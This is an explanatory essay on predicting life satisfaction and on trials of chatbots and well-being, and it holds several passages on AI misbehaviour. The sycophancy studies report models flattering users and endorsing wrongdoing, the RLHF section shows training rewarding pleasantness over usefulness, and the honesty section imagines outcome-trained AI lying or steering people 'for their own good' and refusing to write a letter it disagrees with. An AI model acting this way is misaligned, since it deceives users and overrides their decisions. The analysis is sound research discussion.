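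The painter could try an office job for a year and keep her studio. She would learn how the work feels and whether she misses painting. But keeping a way back might make the office job less satisfying, as with the accountant who could return to her old job.

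## Can other people or AI models predict a person's satisfaction better than that person can?

The painter could ask someone who has already moved to an office job how the work feels, or describe herself to an AI model and ask how satisfied she would be. Either would take much less time than working in an office for a year to find out.

### One stranger's report

Surrogation means predicting one's own feelings from the reports of people who have already had the experience. Gilbert and three colleagues tested it in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In the first of two experiments, college women each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. Beforehand, according to Time magazine, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his age, hometown and favorite book. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him,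 on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy the date.

The women who saw only the stranger's rating made better predictions. Scientific American's *Peers Know You Better Than You Do* reports that they had half as many misses. Few predictions on a 100-point scale are exactly right, so this probably means their average error was about half as large. Only 25 women made predictions, so the true benefit could be quite different. In the second, larger experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation. Again, knowing how another student had reacted helped more than information about the evaluation itself.

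Most of the women thought the profile would be more useful, and independent judges made the same mistake. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that even after the date, women in both groups still wanted the profile next time. Each woman had tried only one method, so she couldn't see which worked better.

The experiments gave people one kind of information and withheld the other. Walsh and Ayton (2009) object in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* that people usually have both in real life. The painter could hear that a former artist enjoys office work and still imagine the office for herself. She might then dismiss the report because she thinks the other artist was never serious about art.

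People also tend to think that a friend's reaction is a better guide to what they will like than a stranger's, and that a friend's advice is better still. In *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. A friend's advice, such as "you'd love it there", is also a forecast, and in *Empathic forecasting*, Pollmann and Finkenauer found that people overestimate how strongly events will affect their friends, much as they do for themselves.

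Barkan recounts a drug company representative's claim that kidney cancer patients preferred 30 straight days of treatment to three ten-day courses with long rests between them, because they wanted to get the suffering over with. Their doctors refused to switch, insisting that treatment without breaks was inhumane. The representative was selling the 30-day drug, but the story shows how a caring expert's guess can differ from a patient's report.

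People may predict someone's satisfaction better by watching that person than by imagining their life. *The Impressive Power of a Stranger's Advice* describes a 2011 experiment by McConnell and colleagues in which observers who watched people's faces predicted their pleasure better than the people themselves did.

### When surrogates mislead

Surrogation works when people react alike. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports Gilbert's view that they often do, especially people from the same community. We can work out how alike they need to be. If the painter takes the average rating of n surrogates as her forecast, her typical error is:

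√(σ² + σ²/n + δ²)

Here σ is how much people's reactions to the experience vary (the standard deviation). The first term is there because she may differ from the average person, and the second because a few surrogates may not represent their group. The last, δ, is the average difference between people who chose the experience and people like her.

Suppose her own forecasts are typically off by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The table uses made-up numbers to show how surrogation would compare.

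| Surrogates | Variation in reactions (σ) | Difference from people like her (δ) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 21 |

When people react to an experience in similar ways, even one stranger's reaction predicts a person's satisfaction better than her own forecast does, but when reactions vary a lot, even ten strangers' reactions don't predict it better. A short date with a stranger is probably closer to the first case, and a change of career to the second.

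Former artists in office jobs are also an unusual group. They may have cared less about art to begin with, and those who hated the office may have left. If ten artists take office jobs, and five rate their lives at 8 while the other five rate theirs at 3 and quit, the average among those who stay is 8, but the average for all ten is 5.5.

Harvard Magazine notes that the surrogate's experience should also be recent, which makes sense because memory distorts feelings. But someone who started the job last week can't tell the painter how it feels after a year.

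### Estimating satisfaction from a profile

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on far more accounts of other people's lives than the painter could collect. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimate the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. The researchers gave the models short profiles based on each person's answers about work, health, sense of freedom and other matters.

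The models' estimates were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, depending on the model. Ordinary regressions, which give each characteristic a fixed weight, were off by 1.37. The regressions had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the actual ratings of 80% of the sample, while the models were given none. The researchers asked the models for an answer from 0 to 10, but the survey's scale ran from 1 to 10, which may have added a little to the models' errors.

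The models did worst with very dissatisfied people and in poorer countries with less internet access, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from. Adjusted for people's circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models placed most countries within half a point of that level. When the researchers told Claude that satisfaction tends to be lower in Sub-Saharan Africa, its errors there shrank but didn't disappear, and its estimates for Latin America also changed.

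Most of the models gave education too much weight, and all four gave income and freedom too little. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models follow associations between words. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers reporting, for example, that hearing unicorn voices made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less satisfied. Three of the four models then changed their estimates even for people with similar-sounding attributes that the papers did not mention, such as a pet dragon. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), concludes that models should not replace people's own reports.

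*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 93,901 people. Within income groups, the models' estimates varied 24 to 60% less than people's actual ratings. Some of this is expected, because a best guess can't reflect information missing from a person's profile, and the estimates from Powdthavee's regressions also varied too little. Still, a model whose estimates vary too little will tend to give a miserable person an ordinary score. The study examined the spread of the estimates, so it doesn't show how close the newer models come to any one person's rating.

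### From present satisfaction to the effect of a choice

Both studies used people's own ratings as the correct answers, so neither tested whether models can predict people's satisfaction better than they can themselves. The painter already knows that her current satisfaction is 5, but she wants to know how satisfied she would be in a year if she took the office job, compared with if she kept painting.

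A model can estimate people's present satisfaction well and still be wrong about how much a change of job would affect it. Suppose office workers average 7 on a satisfaction scale and painters average 5, but half the gap exists because contented people are more likely to take office jobs. A model that relies on these averages would predict that a painter who moved to an office job would gain two points, when the true gain would be one.

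In a further experiment, Powdthavee gave Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 people and changed only their stated income. The model's estimate of their satisfaction rose by 0.154 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, or about 1.4 points from bottom to top. Nobody's actual income had changed, so there was no outcome to show whether the model can predict how more money would affect someone's satisfaction.

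Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, comes closer to forecasting the effect of a choice. A treatment effect is the difference that something like a training program makes to the people who receive it. Vivalt found that more capable models seem to forecast these effects better than older ones, and concluded that such forecasts can be useful in policy and research. But the forecasts are averages for groups. The painter couldn't learn what an office job would do for her even from a perfect forecast that such jobs make former artists one point more satisfied on average.

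AI models seem to be weak at predicting how a person differs from the average. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each survey answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 2 to 11% of the variation in these deviations. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models.

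People's answers were consistent enough to be partly predictable. When one group answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes one kind of music much more than other people do. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Using fuller descriptions of each person helped only a little, as did switching to other models, the most recent of which were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

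These were mostly questions about opinions and preferences, and today's best models may do better. But if the results carry over to satisfaction, asking a model is like consulting a very large number of surrogates. That makes n in the formula large but doesn't reduce σ, and it may not reduce δ either, because people who write about leaving art for an office job aren't a random sample of those who do it.

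A record of someone's own feelings may be more useful than a description of them. Takano and Ehring (2023), in *Affective forecasting as an adaptive learning process*, asked people to rate their feelings repeatedly and predict how they would feel a little later. They compared these predictions with those of a Kalman filter, a formula that updates a running estimate after each rating:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest rating − old estimate)

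K is a number between 0 and 1 and is smaller when ratings fluctuate a lot. Suppose the estimate for someone is 60 and she has just reported an 80. If K is 0.25, the formula predicts 65. People tended to expect their present feeling to continue, so she herself might predict 75.

In two studies with 62 and 87 participants, the formula made smaller errors than people did when predicting their feelings one to three hours ahead, but it had no clear advantage one minute ahead. So a simple formula can predict people's moods more accurately than they can, at least over a few hours in which they aren't choosing between options. The painter couldn't use it to compare her two lives, because she has no ratings from the office. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether a language model can predict people's satisfaction with a choice better than they can.

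### Showing an AI what you want

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares ways of telling an AI agent what a person prefers. The study analyzed the answers of 267 American adults, who made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's past choices, and another received the instructions. Both then predicted which lottery the person would choose in each of 13 new pairs.

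The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions was right 71% of the time, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. With only 13 questions, one answer changes an agent's accuracy by almost eight percentage points, so many people may be in their group by chance.

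The instructions seem to have worked poorly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Instructions also worked less well for people whose choices broke the standard rules of economics. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so under the standard rules she should choose the same prize both times.

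People were also poor at judging which agent would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56% chose the more accurate agent, which is not clearly better than chance.

The experiment counted an answer as right if it matched what the person went on to choose, so it measured agreement with people's preferences. An agent that picks long shots for someone who always chooses them would get a perfect score, even if she always regrets them. The results therefore measure decision utility, not whether the choices made anyone's life more fulfilling. Ellis and Huang note that when stated preferences and choices diverge, for example because people are impatient, it may be unclear what a person truly prefers.

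### A contest that would settle the question

To find out who forecasts best, researchers need a choice that people are willing to leave to chance. For example, a charity could offer artists a lottery between a year's office job and a year's grant to keep making art.

Before the lottery, each artist would predict her life satisfaction and average mood a year later under both options. The surrogate's forecast would be the report of someone who had gone through the same lottery a year earlier, so that reports from people who chose the office wouldn't be used to make forecasts for those who didn't. The model would get whatever the artist was willing to share, such as a diary, her past choices and a few months of mood ratings. The average rating from all the earlier artists should also be tested as a forecast, since Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that it may be hard to beat.

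The researchers would then seal the forecasts, because a prediction that people see can change what they do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two. When an AI kept predicting that they would take two, more of them did, so its accuracy rose although its predictions never changed. Similarly, an artist who has read that she will hate the office might look for reasons to hate it. She would still know her own forecast, which gives it an unfair advantage over the sealed ones. Phone prompts during the year should reduce this advantage, since expectations can affect what people remember. Trials of AI advice don't test whether a model predicts satisfaction better than the person does, because participants see what the model recommends.

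Absolute accuracy would be easy to score, by comparing each forecast for the option an artist received with how she felt. The harder task is to score how well each forecaster picks the better option, since each artist lives through only one. The lottery gets around this. Each forecaster favors one option for each artist, and by chance about half the artists will receive the option it favored. So:

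value of a forecaster = average satisfaction of the artists who happened to receive the option it favored

When the lottery odds are even, this estimates how satisfied the artists would be on average if they all followed that forecaster. Researchers could calculate it for the artists' own forecasts, the surrogates, the average rating and the model, then see which is highest.

Two forecasters can differ in value only when they favor different options for an artist. Suppose the model disagrees with 30% of the artists, and following the model would make those artists half a point more satisfied. In Powdthavee's survey data, life satisfaction within income groups had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 600 artists who disagreed with the model, and so about 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need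 fewer if they adjusted for how satisfied the artists were before the lottery.

No charity is likely to hand out 2,000 jobs and grants by lottery, and nobody could assign marriages that way. A more practical version of the contest, based on Levitt's coin-toss study, would have people who are already undecided record their forecasts before they toss a coin. But the toss changed only about one in nine important decisions in Levitt's study, so this version would need far more people.

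## What have trials found about AI use and people's well-being?

Developers train chatbots partly to produce answers that people like, so an AI model could predict a person's satisfaction well and still give her unhelpful advice. Several recent trials have examined whether people who like an AI's answers, or act on them, end up better off.

### What approval measures

In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. In the usual version, the scores give the chance that a person would pick answer A over answer B:

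1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%.

People make these choices before they have acted on either answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes the choices as quick judgments that are mostly unconnected to what happens when someone uses the answer.

Suppose the painter asks a chatbot whether she should take the office job. One answer praises her dedication to art, and another asks how many months of rent she has saved. She may prefer the first just because it is nicer to read, so her preference doesn't show that art matters most to her or how satisfied she would be after a year in either life. Her approval is a third signal, separate from her stated values and her later satisfaction. It resembles decision utility because she is making a choice, but she is choosing between answers, not deciding whether to take the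 job.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely too heavily on user ratings. Ratings immediately reflect comfort and saved effort, but not a gradual loss of skills or friendships. *Position* (2026) adds that chatbot companies rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked people's approval over a month. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and changed its manner with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to its internal activity as it writes. They made five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of this vector. The versions ranged from cold, formal ones tuned to avoid a relationship with the user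 to warm ones tuned to seek one, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, which looks like hedonic adaptation, while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19.

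People's first impressions therefore correctly indicated which kind of model they would find more engaging a month later (good relative accuracy), but greatly exaggerated the difference (poor absolute accuracy). If the ratings had kept changing at the same pace, the difference would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions.

The table shows the average differences between the warm and cold versions, in points out of 100.

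| What people rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

None of this carried over to people's psychosocial health at the end of the month. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, the difference between people who had used warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). On a measure of loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04, and the true difference could easily be zero. So if warmth improved people's health over the month, the benefit was very small.

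Psychologists distinguish "liking" an experience (getting pleasure from it) from "wanting" it (being driven to seek it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

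Average sadness grew by about 1.9 points a week, even though people felt less understood as the weeks passed. It grew faster with the warm versions of the model. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so some of them may have been sorry that something was ending without craving more of it.

For 23% of participants, ratings of wanting rose while ratings of liking fell, a pattern the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. Ratings can drift for many reasons, so this doesn't show that 23% became dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies an increase from roughly 21% with the cold version to 25% with the warm one.

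Everyone in the main trial used an AI for a month, so the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had only one session and answered the health questions again a month later. People in the main trial who discussed politics every weekday ended up in slightly better emotional health than the people who had one session, but those who discussed personal matters did not. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so this is weak evidence about whether using the AI helped.

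The main trial randomly assigned conversation topics. At first, people found the model more engaging and likeable when they discussed personal matters, but a month later their emotional health was slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) than that of people who had discussed politics.

### Taking an AI's advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) also asked whether people acted on the advice they received, since a person can like an answer and then ignore it. They had 2,302 UK adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to the same AI about hobbies.

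Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Of those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

The advice group had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group right after the conversation, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference between the groups.

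The trial found that, after a few weeks, discussing a problem with the AI had done no more for people's well-being than the control group's casual conversation with it. Because both groups talked to the AI, we can't tell from the trial whether doing so helps or harms people, or whether they would have done better by talking to a friend. The control group also received some advice, since the AI made suggestions about hobbies.

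The trial may also have been too short to detect some benefits. A person the AI advised to change careers might not have had an interview three weeks later. In the coin-toss study, Levitt found a clear gain in happiness from important changes after six months, but not after two.

People who followed the AI's advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already motivated to change may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better. So the fact that someone followed advice is weak evidence that it helped.

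The advice was also safer than it might otherwise have been, because a filter replaced any answer that it flagged as potentially harmful.

### Flattering advice

People may approve of advice because it tells them they are right. AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In each case, the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of these cases.

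The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing AI felt about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

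Suppose the accountant has argued with her husband about her late evenings, and a chatbot assures her she did nothing wrong. She might rate the answer highly and put off apologizing, even though she says family comes first. Her rating would then reward an answer that makes it harder for her to live by her values.

People may not notice when an AI flatters them. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the sycophantic and critical AIs as equally objective.

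These experiments measured people's judgments and intentions after one conversation and didn't check whether anyone was less happy later. They also compared endorsement with criticism, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from each. Some of the people discussing their own conflicts may have had nothing to apologize for.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added an impartial AI and a longer follow-up. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, impartial or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group that got no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks.

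People felt more understood by the sycophantic version of the AI than by the impartial one, and felt better after talking to it. But over the three weeks they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers suspect that friends and family seemed less satisfying because the AI made participants feel almost as well understood. The researchers found no difference in how happy or unhappy people felt overall.

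The difference in social satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was one of many outcomes the study measured. The difference was also between users of two versions of an AI, so it doesn't show that people who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied than they would have been without any AI.

### Advice from a model that knows the person

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who got personalized advice from GPT-4o were no better off than people who had talked about hobbies. Their version of the chatbot had their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than others in the advice group (78% compared with 74%) and had slightly higher well-being than those others at the follow-up.

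*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One version of the chatbot had no personal information, another had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful and competent. Personalization made little difference to how fast these ratings rose. After the first session, however, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalized versions, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous.

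By the end of the trial, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Two of the groups had also become less comfortable asking other people, but the group whose chatbot had a profile from the questionnaire had not. Every group used AI, so the trial can't show that the chatbots caused the decline.

The trial reported no measure of well-being, so it shows only that people's approval grew. Five days is also too short to reveal the kind of decline Kirk and colleagues found, so approval might have fallen later. At the rate they measured, the warm versions would have lost only about one and a half points of their 11-point lead by the fifth session.

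### Giving up AI for two weeks

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that few studies have compared using a chatbot with not using one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants.

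People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than people who went without it for less time, by 0.10 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the other group only about 53% of the time. The two-week group also saw more people in person and did not spend noticeably more or less time working. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not differ significantly from the other group's.

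The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended. By then, people who had taken the longer break also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, two of the basic needs in self-determination theory. But about 30% of participants didn't answer this last survey.

The participants knew how long they had to go without AI, so some may have reported being less lonely because they expected to be. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who valued it more might have missed it more.

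Most of these people had used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. This suggests that using AI can have a downside that users' ratings don't measure. Someone rating an answer about a spreadsheet has no reason to mark it down for replacing a conversation with a colleague.

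Another study followed people for much longer, but they chose for themselves how to use AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained use for companionship to lower well-being and less contact with other people. But becoming unhappy or isolated may also lead people to use an AI companion, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

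### A chatbot that did help

Some trials have found benefits from chatbots built for mental health. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied 977 distressed university students in Israel who wanted psychological support. The researchers randomly assigned them to group therapy, a waiting list, or a chatbot called Kai, which offers exercises based on established therapies.

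Over 12 weeks, average well-being on a 100-point scale rose from 54.9 to 61.4 in the Kai group, barely changed in group therapy (52.4 to 53.1), and fell from 53.0 to 50.4 on the waiting list. Life satisfaction rose only in the Kai group. The Kai group's advantage remained three months later, although about a third of the students had dropped out by then.

The comparison with group therapy may make Kai look more effective than it is, because anxiety rose about as much among students in group therapy as among those on the waiting list, which suggests that the therapy wasn't working well. The students also knew which kind of help they were getting. Still, the trial is good evidence that some chatbots can help, even though the other studies found no benefit. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, finds stronger evidence for structured therapy chatbots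 than for AI companions.

Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others, and their heavier use helped explain why their anxiety fell more. A developer who tracked only how often people returned might not distinguish Kai from a chatbot that people wanted more while liking it less.

### What a good rating shows

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, changing a model so that people liked it more didn't leave them better off. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood but no happier, and were slightly less satisfied with their social lives. So a good rating is weak evidence that an answer will improve someone's life. It doesn't suggest harm either, since most of the differences in well-being were close to zero. None of these trials tested whether people came closer to realizing their own values, which is what fulfillment means in Tiberius's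 theory.

Other experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues show that what people approve of can differ from what they say they want. When 228 people were asked what kinds of support mattered to them, they said they cared much more about getting understanding and validation from those close to them than from an AI. But when 500 other people tried all three versions of the AI, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

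Developers might get better evidence by asking whether an answer was helpful instead of whether people liked it, though this may only reduce the problem, not solve it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm versions more engaging but no more helpful, which fits the finding that their health did not change. But people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues rated conversations with the sycophantic AI as more helpful, and those in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering answers as better.

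The models in several of these trials are now old. Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues used one from November 2024, although they ran their experiments in 2026. Today's models may give advice that helps people more. But that wouldn't make immediate ratings much better evidence, because people would still give them before trying the advice.

Training can also magnify a small mismatch between approval and benefit. Suppose an answer's score is how useful it will be plus how pleasant it is to read. The answer praising the painter's dedication gets 2 for usefulness and 3 for pleasantness, while the question about her rent gets 4 and 0. The praise scores 5 and the question scores 4, so under the formula people like her would prefer the praise 73% of the time. If both answers were equally pleasant, the more useful one would score higher. But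 a developer who trains a model to get the highest possible score is rewarding it for any extra pleasantness, whether or not the advice gets better.

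## Should an AI follow the values people state or the evidence of what fulfills them?

Suppose the accountant who was offered a job an hour's drive away asks an AI assistant to write her acceptance letter. She has told it that family comes first, and it has evidence that people in her position tend to end up slightly less satisfied. Her request, her stated value and the evidence may each support a different response.

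AI researchers often don't separate the values people state from what fulfills them. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and used people's preferences as a stand-in. This approach leaves open what an assistant should do when a person's preference conflicts with what she says she values, or with what would satisfy her.

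### The case for deference

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument for letting people run their own lives. Mill held that an adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to force them to do something. He argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that outsiders who interfere in a purely personal matter will probably get it wrong.

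Part of this argument would hold even if the AI could predict the accountant's satisfaction perfectly, because being able to predict how someone will feel doesn't give you authority over her. A surgeon may know a patient's odds much better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have the operation.

In practice the AI also has much less information than she does. Her husband may be about to lose his job, or she may have promised her father that the children would go to university, and she may not have told the AI. Ahn and colleagues found that AI models are weak at predicting how a person differs from the average. So even an AI whose only goal was her satisfaction would often have reason to defer to her.

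Many behavioral economists treat a choice as a mistake if it depends on how someone describes the options, and try to correct it by working out what the person would have chosen otherwise. Robert Sugden, an economist, objects that this assumes we each have an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which our psychology distorts. An accountant might want a job when she looks at the salary but not when she pictures her children's bedtime. There may be no further fact about what she would want if she gave everything the right amount of attention. An AI that claimed to have discovered her true preference might be substituting its own preference.

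A mistaken theory of happiness could do more harm in a popular AI model than in one person, because the model could give the same bad advice to millions. The models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested all underestimated how closely income and freedom correlate with life satisfaction. If assistants acted on such estimates, they might steer many people away from better-paid jobs.

An AI that defers to people's stated values can still voice disagreement. Mill thought it acceptable to reason with people, or even plead with them, as long as they remained free to ignore the advice.

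It also doesn't settle which of a person's wishes to follow when they conflict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions are hers, so "do what Alice wants" doesn't determine which one to follow. The accountant's case is similar if her wish to put family first conflicts with her request for an acceptance letter.

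*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, because her preferences often derive from her values. That seems right when a request clearly conflicts with her values, but an assistant could easily imagine a conflict where there isn't one. For example, an accountant who wants a high salary may want it for her family's sake.

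### The case for outcomes

People mostly ask for advice because they want something to go well. *Position* argues that developers should therefore judge AI by results rather than approval. For example, they would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, and advice about a quarrel by whether the relationship recovers. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them, so on this view training on approval doesn't respect users' values.

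This is closer to deference than it sounds, because the user's own goal determines which outcome counts. If the accountant wants the job in order to be happier, the right test is her later happiness, but if she wants it to pay for university, the test is whether she can pay. When the goal is in dispute, *Position* treats the choice as a legitimate trade-off between values and allows different answers.

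Results are also harder to game than approval, since nobody can flatter an outcome. Developers can choose the measure before the AI gives its answer, and can grade its forecasts so that honesty earns the best score. Suppose an AI gives a probability p that the accountant will be less satisfied in the new job. Its penalty is (1 − p)² if she is and p² if she isn't. If the AI's own estimate is 70%, its expected penalty is:

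0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

This is lowest when p is exactly 0.7, so the AI has nothing to gain by exaggerating.

That protection works only when developers grade the forecast. If they reward the AI for how satisfied the accountant turns out to be, it may do better by exaggerating. *Position* acknowledges that too much confidence in a treatment can make a patient more likely to stick to it, and that leaving out some good news can get a doomed business plan abandoned. A system judged purely on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. It might tell the accountant that her new employer has a terrible reputation, or assure her after she has signed that everyone gets used to the drive.

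The proposed solution is to make honesty a fixed constraint instead of one goal among several. Suppose a lie would raise a user's satisfaction by 0.5 points, and the developers subtract 0.3 points for dishonesty. The lie still comes out 0.2 points ahead. They could raise the penalty, but the AI would still favor a lie whose benefit was larger than the new penalty. A constraint rules out the lie whatever its benefit, so the AI has to choose the best honest answer.

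It is not obvious where honesty ends.

 

*Position* counts strategically incomplete answers as dishonest, but lets an AI choose its framing and emphasis as an honest doctor would. An AI could tell the accountant that the drive takes 60 minutes, or that she will get home after the children have eaten. Both are true, but they may lead her to different decisions. If the AI picks the description it expects to lead to the better decision for her, it steers her without saying anything false. To respect the spirit of the constraint, it would have to give her both descriptions.

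An honest AI could still be bossy. It could tell her that it thinks the job is a mistake and then refuse to write the letter. So an outcome-based system needs a second limit, on how far it may go against a person's decision.

### Correcting facts without choosing ends

One compromise is to let an AI correct people's factual beliefs but not their values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that an AI should at least not make people more wrong about the facts that shape their preferences, and may help them become less wrong where there is reliable evidence. This rule does not apply to moral disagreements.

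The AI should tell the accountant that the drive takes 80 minutes in morning traffic if she believes it takes an hour, but it has no factual error to correct if she believes that providing for her children matters more than seeing them every evening.

Her prediction that she will be happier is a factual claim, even though it is about her own feelings, because she could later judge it to have been wrong. Sugden's objection therefore has less force against correcting forecasts than against correcting preferences. There will be a fact about how she feels next year, but there may be no fact about what she would prefer if she were perfectly rational. The AI can dispute her forecast and still let her decide how much her happiness matters, but it should dispute the forecast cautiously because the evidence is mostly about other people.

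Kanwal and Tran also want AI to avoid worsening conflicts between a person's goals and her deeper commitments. In their example, which is close to the accountant's case, someone pursues a higher income to support a family, but the extra work undermines family life. They suggest the person may need to revise the goal so that it supports the commitment again.

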